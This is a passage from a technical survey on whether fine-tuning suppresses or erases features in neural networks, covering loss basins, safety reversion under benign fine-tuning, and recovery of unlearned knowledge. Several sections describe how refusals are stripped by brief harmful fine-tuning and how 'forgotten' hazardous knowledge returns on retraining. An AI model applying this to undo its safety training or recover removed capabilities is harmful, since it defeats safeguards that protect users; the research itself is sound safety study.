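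Researchers added a small box to images of ten kinds of object, and the box's position indicated the class. They trained networks on these images and then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, there was no loss barrier between the networks before and after fine-tuning, and both relied on the box when it was present. At a large learning rate, there was a barrier, and the fine-tuned network ignored the box.

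Barriers also appeared, even at small learning rates, when the box had predicted the class perfectly during pretraining. Those networks had learned to ignore the objects, so they had no useful features to reuse on images without boxes, and fine-tuning had to build some. This fits the gating thesis, which applies only when pretraining has supplied relevant features.

The next table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 after fine-tuning on 2,500 images without boxes. In pretraining, 60% of the images had a box. The last row is for connectivity-based fine-tuning, which Lubana and colleagues designed to force a barrier between the old and new weights.

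| Method | No box | Correct box | Box in random place | Correct box, random object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network classified images without boxes fairly well but followed the box again whenever one appeared. The fine-tuning data never contained a box, so the loss did not penalize using it. The connectivity-based method nearly eliminated this dependence with little drop in accuracy. However, it also trained on images with boxes, which the other two methods did not use during fine-tuning, so the barrier may not fully explain the improvement.

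Lubana and colleagues don't claim that networks without a barrier between them must use the same mechanism, which would be the converse of their conjecture. In a linear model, for example, every point between two exact solutions is also an exact solution, even if the two solutions rely on completely different inputs.

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, looked for barriers in a more recent language model, Qwen3-4B, by training LoRA adapters on written solutions to maths problems. At the lowest learning rate, two supervised runs with different random seeds produced updates with a cosine similarity of only 0.07, but there was no barrier between them. The updates' main output directions were nearly identical (0.99), while their input directions were almost unrelated (0.07). Nikolich and colleagues trace the difference to each LoRA's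 random initial matrix. Very different weight changes can therefore have much the same effect.

They also report a sharp barrier between DPO and a method related to supervised fine-tuning, but the evidence is unconvincing. The losses they list on the way to the DPO model are 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, and the last is the DPO model's own loss, so the listed losses rise to the end point without peaking before it. The DPO model's loss is probably high because it is measured on a bare final answer placed directly after the question, whereas the model usually reasons at length before it answers. The DPO model was the most accurate of the models compared.

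### How wide the basins are

Another way to measure a network's basin is to add random noise to its weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, did this to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, then tested general knowledge, maths, programming and refusal of harmful requests. As the noise grew, each score stayed almost constant up to some point and then collapsed. In a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, performance declined gradually instead. The flat region was wider in larger models and widened during pretraining.

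These basins differ from the ones Neyshabur and colleagues studied because Chen and colleagues score each answer as right or wrong. When they used the probability of the answer instead, the landscape was smooth, without a flat floor. A model can become less confident in a correct answer while its score stays the same, so some of the flatness comes from the scoring. Chen and colleagues argue that the scoring does not explain all of it, because models inside the basin often reworded their answers but still reached the right conclusion.

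Even a small step along the worst direction they could find, however, destroyed every ability they tested. High-dimensional geometry explains how both results can be true. If every weight in a model with 7.6 billion weights receives independent noise with standard deviation σ = 0.003, the total change has length 0.003 × √(7.6 × 10⁹), or about 260. Its typical component along any one fixed direction is only 0.003, so random noise can change the weights a lot overall while barely moving them in the few directions that matter.

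Fine-tuning follows gradients, which point in directions that change the output, so its changes to the weights aren't random. Chen and colleagues found that the effect of these changes depended on the data. The change from Qwen2.5-7B to an officially released successor behaved much like random noise, while fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, gave a narrower basin. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples destroyed the model's refusals but left its other scores intact.

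They also derive a limit on how much ability any fine-tuning can remove. If the original model has an average score of p under noise of size σ, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance d, the fine-tuned model's average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The proof compares two clouds of noisy weights, one around the original model and one around the fine-tuned model. If the centres are close together relative to σ, the clouds overlap so much that their average scores can't differ greatly.

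For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. Moving the weights by 0.003 leaves a guaranteed score of 0.61, and moving them by 0.006 leaves 0.24. Real fine-tuning moves the weights much further. The supervised LoRA updates of Nikolich and colleagues had a length of about 2.8 on a smaller model, and even their reinforcement-learning update had a length of 0.30. At 0.30, d/σ is 100 and the guaranteed score is effectively zero. The formula gives a bound for the worst case, in which the change lies entirely along the most damaging direction, so it cannot explain why ordinary fine-tuning usually does so little damage.

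Experimental evidence that a wide basin helps is more encouraging. Chen and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2 model while adding noise to its weights, which widened its basin. When fine-tuned, the model lost less of its earlier ability than models pretrained with standard methods. But it had only 127 million weights, and larger models may respond differently.

### Random improvements near the pretrained weights

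If random changes are mostly harmless, some of them may even help. *Neural Thickets* tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The researchers, Gan and Isola, defined solution density as the probability that a random weight change ε improves a model's score s by at least m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

With a noise level of 0.005 per weight, the density of better models around the pretrained weights rose steadily with model size. Most changes lowered the accuracy of small models, while many improved larger ones. The improved models tended to be specialists, because the changes that helped most on one task often hurt on others.

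This need not contradict Chen and colleagues, who concluded with 99% confidence that at least 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's refusals exactly unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. The two studies measured different tasks. A refusal that the model gives with near certainty can withstand a lot of noise, whereas a small change to the weights may let the model solve a maths problem it only just fails. Pretraining also minimises the average loss over many kinds of text. That average can be flat even if the loss on each task has peaks and valleys, as long as improvements on some tasks offset declines on others.

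Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a tiny network that predicts the next value of a signal, which they tested on a straight line. Without pretraining, random changes to the weights barely altered the predictions. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network already fitted the test line almost perfectly, so random changes could hardly improve it. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, different random changes produced different continuations, and some of them matched the line. In this small example, random changes seem to select among patterns the network has already learned, much as gating would.

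They then turned the idea into a training method that generates thousands of randomly changed models, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of problems, and combines their answers by vote. On GSM8K, this raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 86.7%. About three fifths of the newly correct answers (19.0 percentage points) came from fixing the answer format, and the other 12.3 points came from problems that the original model had got wrong.

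Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found a simpler explanation. They left every weight unchanged, gave each copy of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, then selected the best copies and let them vote, as before. They also tried voting alone, using ordinary random samples from the original model. The table shows the accuracies for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

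| Task | Original | Random weight changes | Random token preferences | Voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

Random token preferences did about as well as random weight changes, and voting alone accounted for most of the gain on the maths tasks. Dufour and colleagues recovered much of the gain on Countdown by changing a single layer. On USPTO, the token preferences helped partly by making the model give the most common answer more often.

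Their results mean that large gains from random weight changes are poor evidence of useful structure near the pretrained weights, though they acknowledge that such structure could still exist. The gains also don't require the features to change, since a fixed preference for certain tokens takes effect after the last layer. Inside the network, a random weight change may act partly like the constant pushes in Gröger and colleagues' work, where random LoRAs also moved most inputs in a common direction.

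### Drifting back to an earlier state

If pretraining creates a broad basin and safety training moves the model only a short way within or near it, later training might carry the model back. This would explain why models often become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. Ji and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea, called elasticity, which *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises. They treat a language model as a compressed record of its training data. Because there is far more pretraining data than safety data, they argue, the model resists safety training and tends to rebound when trained further on other data. They found that more deeply aligned models rebounded faster, and that the effect was stronger in larger models.

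The drift can be towards harmful or harmless behaviour. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a driving force, which depends on the new data, opposed by a rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state and kernel. It reports resistance in both directions, including in models that earlier fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned.

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) propose a way to test whether fine-tuning moves a safety-trained model back toward an earlier state. That state is a model that can chat but has had no safety training. Companies rarely release such models, so Poppi and Lukas made substitutes by briefly fine-tuning base models on ordinary helpful conversations. They then averaged each model's late-layer activations over 128 harmful prompts. The reversion direction runs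 from the safety-trained model's average to the substitute's average. For Llama-3.1-8B, nine substitutes built from three datasets gave similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.86.

Next they fine-tuned the safety-trained model on harmless instructions, maths or data formatting, and calculated

reversion score = net movement along the direction / total length of the path

For a path made of the steps (3, 4) and (3, −4), the net movement along the first axis is 6 and the path length is 10, so the score is 60%. In five runs done after the method was fixed, the combined score was 29.5%. Directions that reflected only random variation between prompts scored below 6.8% in 95% of cases. The cosine similarity between the model's overall change and the reversion direction rose from 0.44 after one training step to 0.66 after 100.

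This is good evidence of a shared direction but weaker evidence of a return. Both the helpful-only models and the fine-tuned ones had trained on ordinary requests with compliant answers, so they could have moved in the same direction because they were learning similar things. Poppi and Lukas acknowledge that their random comparison does not rule this out. A stricter test would take two models with the same current behaviour but different training histories and check whether each drifts towards its own earlier state.

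When training models on Alpaca, they also changed the objective to oppose or reinforce movement along the direction. The table shows the share of responses to harmful prompts that an automatic judge rated unsafe.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Movement opposed | Movement reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.2% | 18.3% | 1.7% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8% | 24.6% | 5.7% | 48.8% |
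| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.4% | 15.7% | 6.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2% | 17.1% | 3.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.8% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2% | 17.2% | 9.9% | 33.8% |

The order is the same in all six models, but opposing movement along random directions also helped. In a separate comparison, five random directions reduced unsafe responses by an average of 9.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the reversion direction. One of the five did not help, and nobody could have known in advance which one, so the reversion direction is a more predictable choice, though not the only effective one.

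These measurements concern the direction of movement in activation space, so they don't show that the earlier state lies in a deeper or wider basin. Poppi and Lukas limit their claim to the neighbourhood of each safety-trained model. The measurements do suggest what the drift changes, because at the first token of an answer to a harmful prompt, moving along the direction favours words that engage with the request over words that begin a refusal. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training mostly changes how answers begin and leaves the ability to continue them intact.

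### From low loss to surviving features

Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but keeps it in the same loss basin, so that the loss on pretraining data stays low all the way from the old weights to the new ones. Any feature that greatly reduces that loss must then still work or have been replaced by an equivalent, and the change in behaviour must be confined to inputs that are rare in the pretraining data. A context-dependent gate would meet both conditions, for example by turning off a feature only in conversations with a user. But so would a new feature that is active only in such conversations. A shared basin is evidence that fine-tuning has kept the features that matter for pretraining loss, but it doesn't rule out new ones.

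Low loss is also compatible with some reorganisation of the old features. Suppose one layer writes a feature along some direction, the next layer reads along it, and fine-tuning turns both by an angle α. The network works the same before and after fine-tuning, but halfway between the two sets of weights the signal has (1 + cos α)/2 of its original strength. A turn of 20 degrees weakens it by only 3%, which would hardly show up as a loss barrier, while a turn of 90 degrees would halve it.

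The inference is much weaker for features that barely affect the pretraining loss. If a feature matters for one token in 100,000, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 2, the average loss rises by 0.00002. Fine-tuning could erase many such features without creating a measurable barrier. Some of them may matter greatly for safety, such as knowledge of a rare but dangerous procedure. Overall scores can also miss important changes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model stopped refusing after harmful fine-tuning, while its general knowledge, maths and programming scores stayed intact.

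The loss also can't be used to tell suppression from unlearning, because it depends only on the output. This limits what interpolation can show about models trained to unlearn something. The test is more sensitive when the data depend on the feature in question. Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuned networks looked normal on images without boxes, but images with boxes showed that the old feature still worked.

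## Tests of whether fine-tuning gated or rewrote

A low loss is compatible with both suppression and unlearning, so researchers use four main tests to tell them apart: reading a feature from the activations (probing), deleting selected parts of the network (pruning), matching features between the original and fine-tuned models, and training the network again (relearning).

### What each test can show

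A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If it still works after fine-tuning, the information is there in a form that a later layer could use. But the network may not be using it, and even a random network preserves a good deal of information about its input, so the test needs a comparison network that never learned the feature. A failed probe doesn't prove that the feature is gone, either. If fine-tuning has changed the direction that represents the feature in a layer's activations, a probe fitted to the original activations will miss it, while a new probe may find it easily.

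Pruning sets selected weights or units to zero. If this brings an old behaviour back, the remaining weights must already contain most of the computation. The argument is strongest when removing a few units is enough. Choosing which 10 of 1,000 units to remove adds only about 78 bits of information, whereas choosing any subset adds 1,000 bits, which may be enough to create a function the network did not compute before. However, pruning a few units will miss suppression made up of slight shifts across thousands of units, as in the toxicity experiments.

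Researchers often compare features directly with a sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of them active at a time. A crosscoder does this for two models at once and gives each feature a separate direction and strength in each model. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Suppression or Deletion* that sparse autoencoders can extract features even from networks with random weights.

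Their own experiment illustrates another difficulty. They took image classifiers that 12 unlearning methods had trained to forget a class, such as birds, and adjusted the features for that class using the original model's activations:

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

Most of the classifiers recognised the class again. Even a pretrained network retrained without any birds went from 0% to 99.6% at one layer. But the original model supplies the missing information, amplified tenfold, so the result shows that later layers respond to the feature, not that the unlearned network still computes it. Resetting layers gave 0% recovery, but this too could mean only that the new layers no longer respond to the feature.

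### From counting a's to counting b's

Jain and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the gating thesis. They define a capability as a function whose result a linear readout can recover at some layer, so a model can have a capability without showing it in its output. They trained small transformers on strings from a formal grammar (a set of rules for generating sequences) and on tasks such as counting one of the letters. In the most informative runs, they pretrained the models mostly to count a's, then fine-tuned them only to count b's.

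In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could find the number of b's by counting the a's and adding one. On a string with four a's and nine b's, that shortcut gives 5 instead of 9. When only 0.1% of the pretraining questions had been about b's, the model generally did well only on strings that kept the pattern. To learn to count b's, it needed a higher learning rate and some fine-tuning strings that broke the pattern. When questions about b's had been common in pretraining, the model learned to count b's even if most of the fine-tuning strings followed the pattern.

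Jain and colleagues call the small addition to an old capability a wrapper. To find it, they searched for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the network's ability to count a's, and performance on b's fell correspondingly. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's after most fine-tuning runs. Their accuracy dropped only when fine-tuning used a tenth of the pretraining rate and the old ability was useful only for the shortcut.

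The same pattern appeared with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know exactly what the model computes before fine-tuning. The original model attended only to a's, and it still did after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. The attention changed only when the learning rate was higher and the data contained no shortcut.

Finally, they trained the models to count a's again. The control was a model that had learned to count b's in pretraining and had never counted a's.

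| Model | Iterations needed to count a's |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, pretraining often included b's | 100–1,000 |
| Fine-tuned, pretraining rarely included b's | About 3,000 |
| Control | 4,500, and only at the higher learning rate |

In the second row, the earlier training reduced the iterations needed by only about a third, although pruning a few neurons could restore the same ability. Gradient descent may not take the shortest route to removing a wrapper, so slow relearning can lead us to underestimate how much has survived.

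Jain and colleagues then tried a more realistic case, with models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table compares a fine-tuned model with a control that had seen no twists in pretraining. Both started from the same share of twists, as judged by a classifier.

| Iterations of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
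|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on twists, then trained to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The advantage is clear early in retraining but gone by 3,000 iterations, so testing only at the end would have missed it. Probing also showed that fine-tuning had removed little of the information about twists, especially at the lower learning rate.

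### Why fast relearning needs a control

These results would be much harder to interpret without such controls, because related knowledge also speeds up learning. A model that can count b's has most of what it needs to count a's, and a model that writes good stories has most of what it needs to write a plot twist.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, uses a particularly careful control. Zhou trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented facts in three ways. The first used the correct answer to a question, the second used the same names and answers without connecting them, and the third used a wrong answer to the question. Zhou then trained all three versions on the same stream of new facts until they had partly forgotten the old ones.

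When Zhou retaught the correct answers, the first copy's odds of giving them rose by about 19% more than the second's, averaged over measurements in the first 16 updates. The third copy had no such advantage, so practice at answering the question could not explain the result. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning a new fact. The old fact had left a real trace, but relearning it was much closer to learning afresh than to reopening a gate. The first copy still had somewhat better odds before relearning began, but adjusting for this did not remove its advantage.

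*Lost but not erased* (2026) reports a similar reduction in relearning time for a speech model that was trained on one language and then switched to another. The model relearned its first language in 14.3% fewer steps than models never trained on that language, and in 12.8% fewer than a model that had switched from a third language. Most of the advantage was therefore specific to the first language. Swapping layers between models showed that the advantage came mainly from the earliest layers.

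Retraining on some forgotten facts and testing on others also helps rule out ordinary learning. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) retrains the unlearned model and the original model in the same way, then defines the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's. Accuracies of 72% and 80%, for example, give a recovery rate of 90%. For knowledge from pretraining, accuracy returned close to its original level. Because the retraining data did not contain the answers to the held-out facts, this is much stronger evidence of suppression than quick relearning of the same facts.

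A model can fail to recover forgotten knowledge even if it still holds that knowledge, because recovery depends on the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that text with a similar sentence structure could bring back forgotten details when text on the same topic did not. A model may also fail to recover because it is too damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attributes the apparent resistance of some unlearned models to a general collapse in their behaviour. Conversely, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes a classifier that recovered the forgotten class within five passes through the data but scored 0% on everything it was supposed to retain.

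The number of steps to recovery can also be too coarse a measure. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edited model recovered a secret after one step of direct training, while the unedited model took two to reach the same threshold. A probe could read the secret perfectly throughout, which is better evidence that the edit had not removed it. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) instead add up the excess error over the whole relearning curve. Errors of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give a delay of 1.4, while errors of 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0 give 0.9, although both models start and finish with the same error. They also prove an upper limit on the delay for convex losses, but a guarantee of removal would need a lower limit.

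### When features outlast the behaviour

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their grammar models for 10,000 iterations. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that much longer training can erode features that survived the initial suppression. They used a grammar in which each symbol can expand into any of several pairs of symbols, over as many as four levels. They pretrained models on all the rules, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some, such as three of the six expansions for each symbol. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules, so the experiment isolated what happens to rules that drop out of the data.

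The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in the sequences they generated. But when a deleted rule appeared earlier in a sequence, they could still interpret it and predict the next token almost perfectly. Their activations also represented it as equivalent to the rules they had kept. Both abilities deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

According to Luo and colleagues, suppression is faster than erosion because it follows a consistent gradient, while erosion comes from noise that accumulates after the behaviour has already changed. Adam, the optimiser they used, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random. With η = 0.0001, a weight moves about 0.01 in 100 consistent steps or 10,000 random ones. Lowering η to 0.00001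 raises those step counts to 1,000 and 1,000,000. This matches their measurements, in which suppression time grew as 1/η and erosion time as 1/η². A lower learning rate therefore lengthens the period in which a feature is intact but unused.

Weight decay made the erosion happen sooner, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation in a model pretrained on bilingual text and fine-tuned on one of the languages.

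*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 paper on Gemma 3, reports that switching off a single French-specific feature stopped the model from producing French but did not affect its comprehension of French or its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is a clear example of gating, although the researchers switched the feature off directly instead of fine-tuning the model. Testing only whether the model could write French would have suggested that it had lost the language.

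### What changes in a reasoning model

Reasoning models are a harder test of the thesis because fine-tuning appears to give them a new skill. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025) uses crosscoders to compare models before and after supervised training on written chains of reasoning. Training repurposed features that both models shared and suppressed features found only in the base model.

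The researchers then blocked the gradients for each group of features during training. The gain in reasoning disappeared when they blocked the gradients for the shared features, but remained when they blocked those for the base-only features. The suppression was therefore a side effect that the gain did not require, and it may help explain why such training often harms general performance. Strengthening the relevant features in the base model improved its reasoning by only 3.46%, so strengthening existing features did not reproduce the full effect of training. "Repurposing" could also include some rewriting, if a shared feature came to respond to different inputs.

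A more specific example is backtracking, when a model stops to reconsider its reasoning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* identifies a direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations that induces backtracking when added to a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. So the base model already contained part of the mechanism, though the researchers suspect that several other directions are involved.

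*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* used a crosscoder to compare Qwen models and found significantly different directions for reasoning features after training on another model's reasoning. This is evidence that fine-tuning did more than change the features' strength, as gating would. To show that it rewrote them, researchers would also need evidence that the features now respond to different inputs or that other layers now compute them differently.

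### Neurons that hide an answer

Training can also be deliberately aimed at removing knowledge, but the usual methods often produce another gate. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured how each neuron contributed to the probability P of an answer that the model was supposed to forget:

influence = activation × ∂P/∂activation

A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 has an influence of 0.2, so it supports the answer. If the gradient were −0.1, the neuron would oppose the answer. The main change after unlearning was an increase in negative influences, whereas positive influences should have shrunk if the knowledge had been removed. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible for this increase "spurious unlearning neurons" and found them mostly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens the model uses.

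Reading the answer from intermediate layers supported this interpretation. In some layers of a conventionally unlearned model, the readout was right only about 20% of the time when the choice was between the correct answer and a random alternative, compared with 50% for guessing. Those layers still contained the answer, because reversing the readout would make it right about 80% of the time.

Their alternative adds a penalty that discourages new negative influences, so that training has to reduce the positive ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, both this method and gradient difference, which it builds on, initially brought accuracy on the forgotten facts to 0%. After the model retrained on a tenth of those facts, its accuracy on the others rose to 48% with gradient difference but only 15% with the penalty. Accuracy on related facts it was supposed to keep fell from 89% to 81% and 85% respectively. On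 a second dataset, the penalty reduced recovery after retraining on forgotten examples, but not after training on unrelated instructions. The penalty therefore removes more than gradient difference does, but doesn't reliably remove everything.

### Moving further from the original weights

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, had a clearer standard of success because their image classifiers were small enough to retrain from scratch without the data to be forgotten. They chose unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which a network is unlikely to classify correctly unless it has memorised them. Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on these pictures to around 50%, about the level of the retrained network. Further training on only the retained pictures then raised the unlearned networks' accuracy to nearly 100%, while the retrained network's accuracy did not change.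 The unlearned networks had evidently kept most of what they had memorised.

The methods that resisted this recovery had moved the weights further from their original values. They also tended to leave a loss barrier between the old and new weights, as retraining from scratch did. Siddiqui and colleagues used these observations to design three methods:

- adding random noise to every weight and then training on the retained data
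- rewarding distance from the original weights while training on that data
- raising the loss halfway between the old and new weights, using Lubana and colleagues' connectivity-based fine-tuning

The first two methods were much more resistant to relearning than earlier methods. The third created a larger barrier but moved the weights less, and it was less effective, so the distance the weights moved predicted resistance better than the size of the barrier did. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, which makes sense if the same weights support both the memorised examples and the general ability.

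Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, also looked for barriers in language models. They began by testing models at points along the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. Along this line, the ability to repeat text word for word declined before knowledge of its content did, a pattern they describe as suppressing first and unlearning later. Training may not have followed the same line through weight space, so the changes may not have occurred in that order during training.

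Most unlearned models had no smooth connection to a model retrained without the forgotten data, even when the two performed similarly, which suggests that they relied on different mechanisms. On the measures of forgetting, the largest barrier between two models averaged 3.0 when they differed only in their random seed, but 8.8 when only one had trained on examples in a planned order and 8.1 when only one had used an optimiser that accounts for curvature.

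Cheng and Amiri also treat a smooth connection as evidence that two methods share a mechanism, but a smooth connection does not imply a shared mechanism, as the last section explained. Their own results show that models in a shared basin can still behave very differently. Along one path where the models forgot and retained about equally well, a measure of privacy leakage ranged from −100 to +100, where 0 is ideal.

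### Which weights move, and the cost

Distance has a similar weakness, because random damage also moves the weights a long way and can stop a model from relearning anything. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that which weights move matters more than how far they move. They score each weight by multiplying its size by its input's activity on the forgotten data, then dividing by that input's activity on the retained data. A weight of 0.5 whose input has strength 4 on the forgotten data and 1 on the retained data scores 2. If the two strengths were swapped, it would score 0.125. Their predictor increases when weights that matter mainly for the forgotten data change, and decreases when other weights change.

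Across 30 unlearned models that still worked, this predictor had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of forgotten material that returned, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models made with the paper's own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The suggested mechanism is that training on retained data can barely change a weight whose input is inactive on that data, because the gradient on a weight is proportional to its input's activity. A closed gate protects an old feature in the same way, but here the protection preserves the deletion. It weakens when new data activate those inputs again.

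They used the same idea to choose which weights to set to zero. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on cybersecurity questions and uses MMLU to measure retained ability. RMU is a common method that disrupts a model's activations on unwanted topics.

| Model | Cybersecurity accuracy | After training on retained data | MMLU before that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
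| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Earlier selective pruning | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' pruning | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

RMU reduced general knowledge only slightly, but most of its effect disappeared with further training. The new pruning method had a lasting effect, but it lowered the MMLU score by 12 points and the cybersecurity score by 15. The pruned model still scored far above the 25% expected from guessing on the four-option cybersecurity questions.
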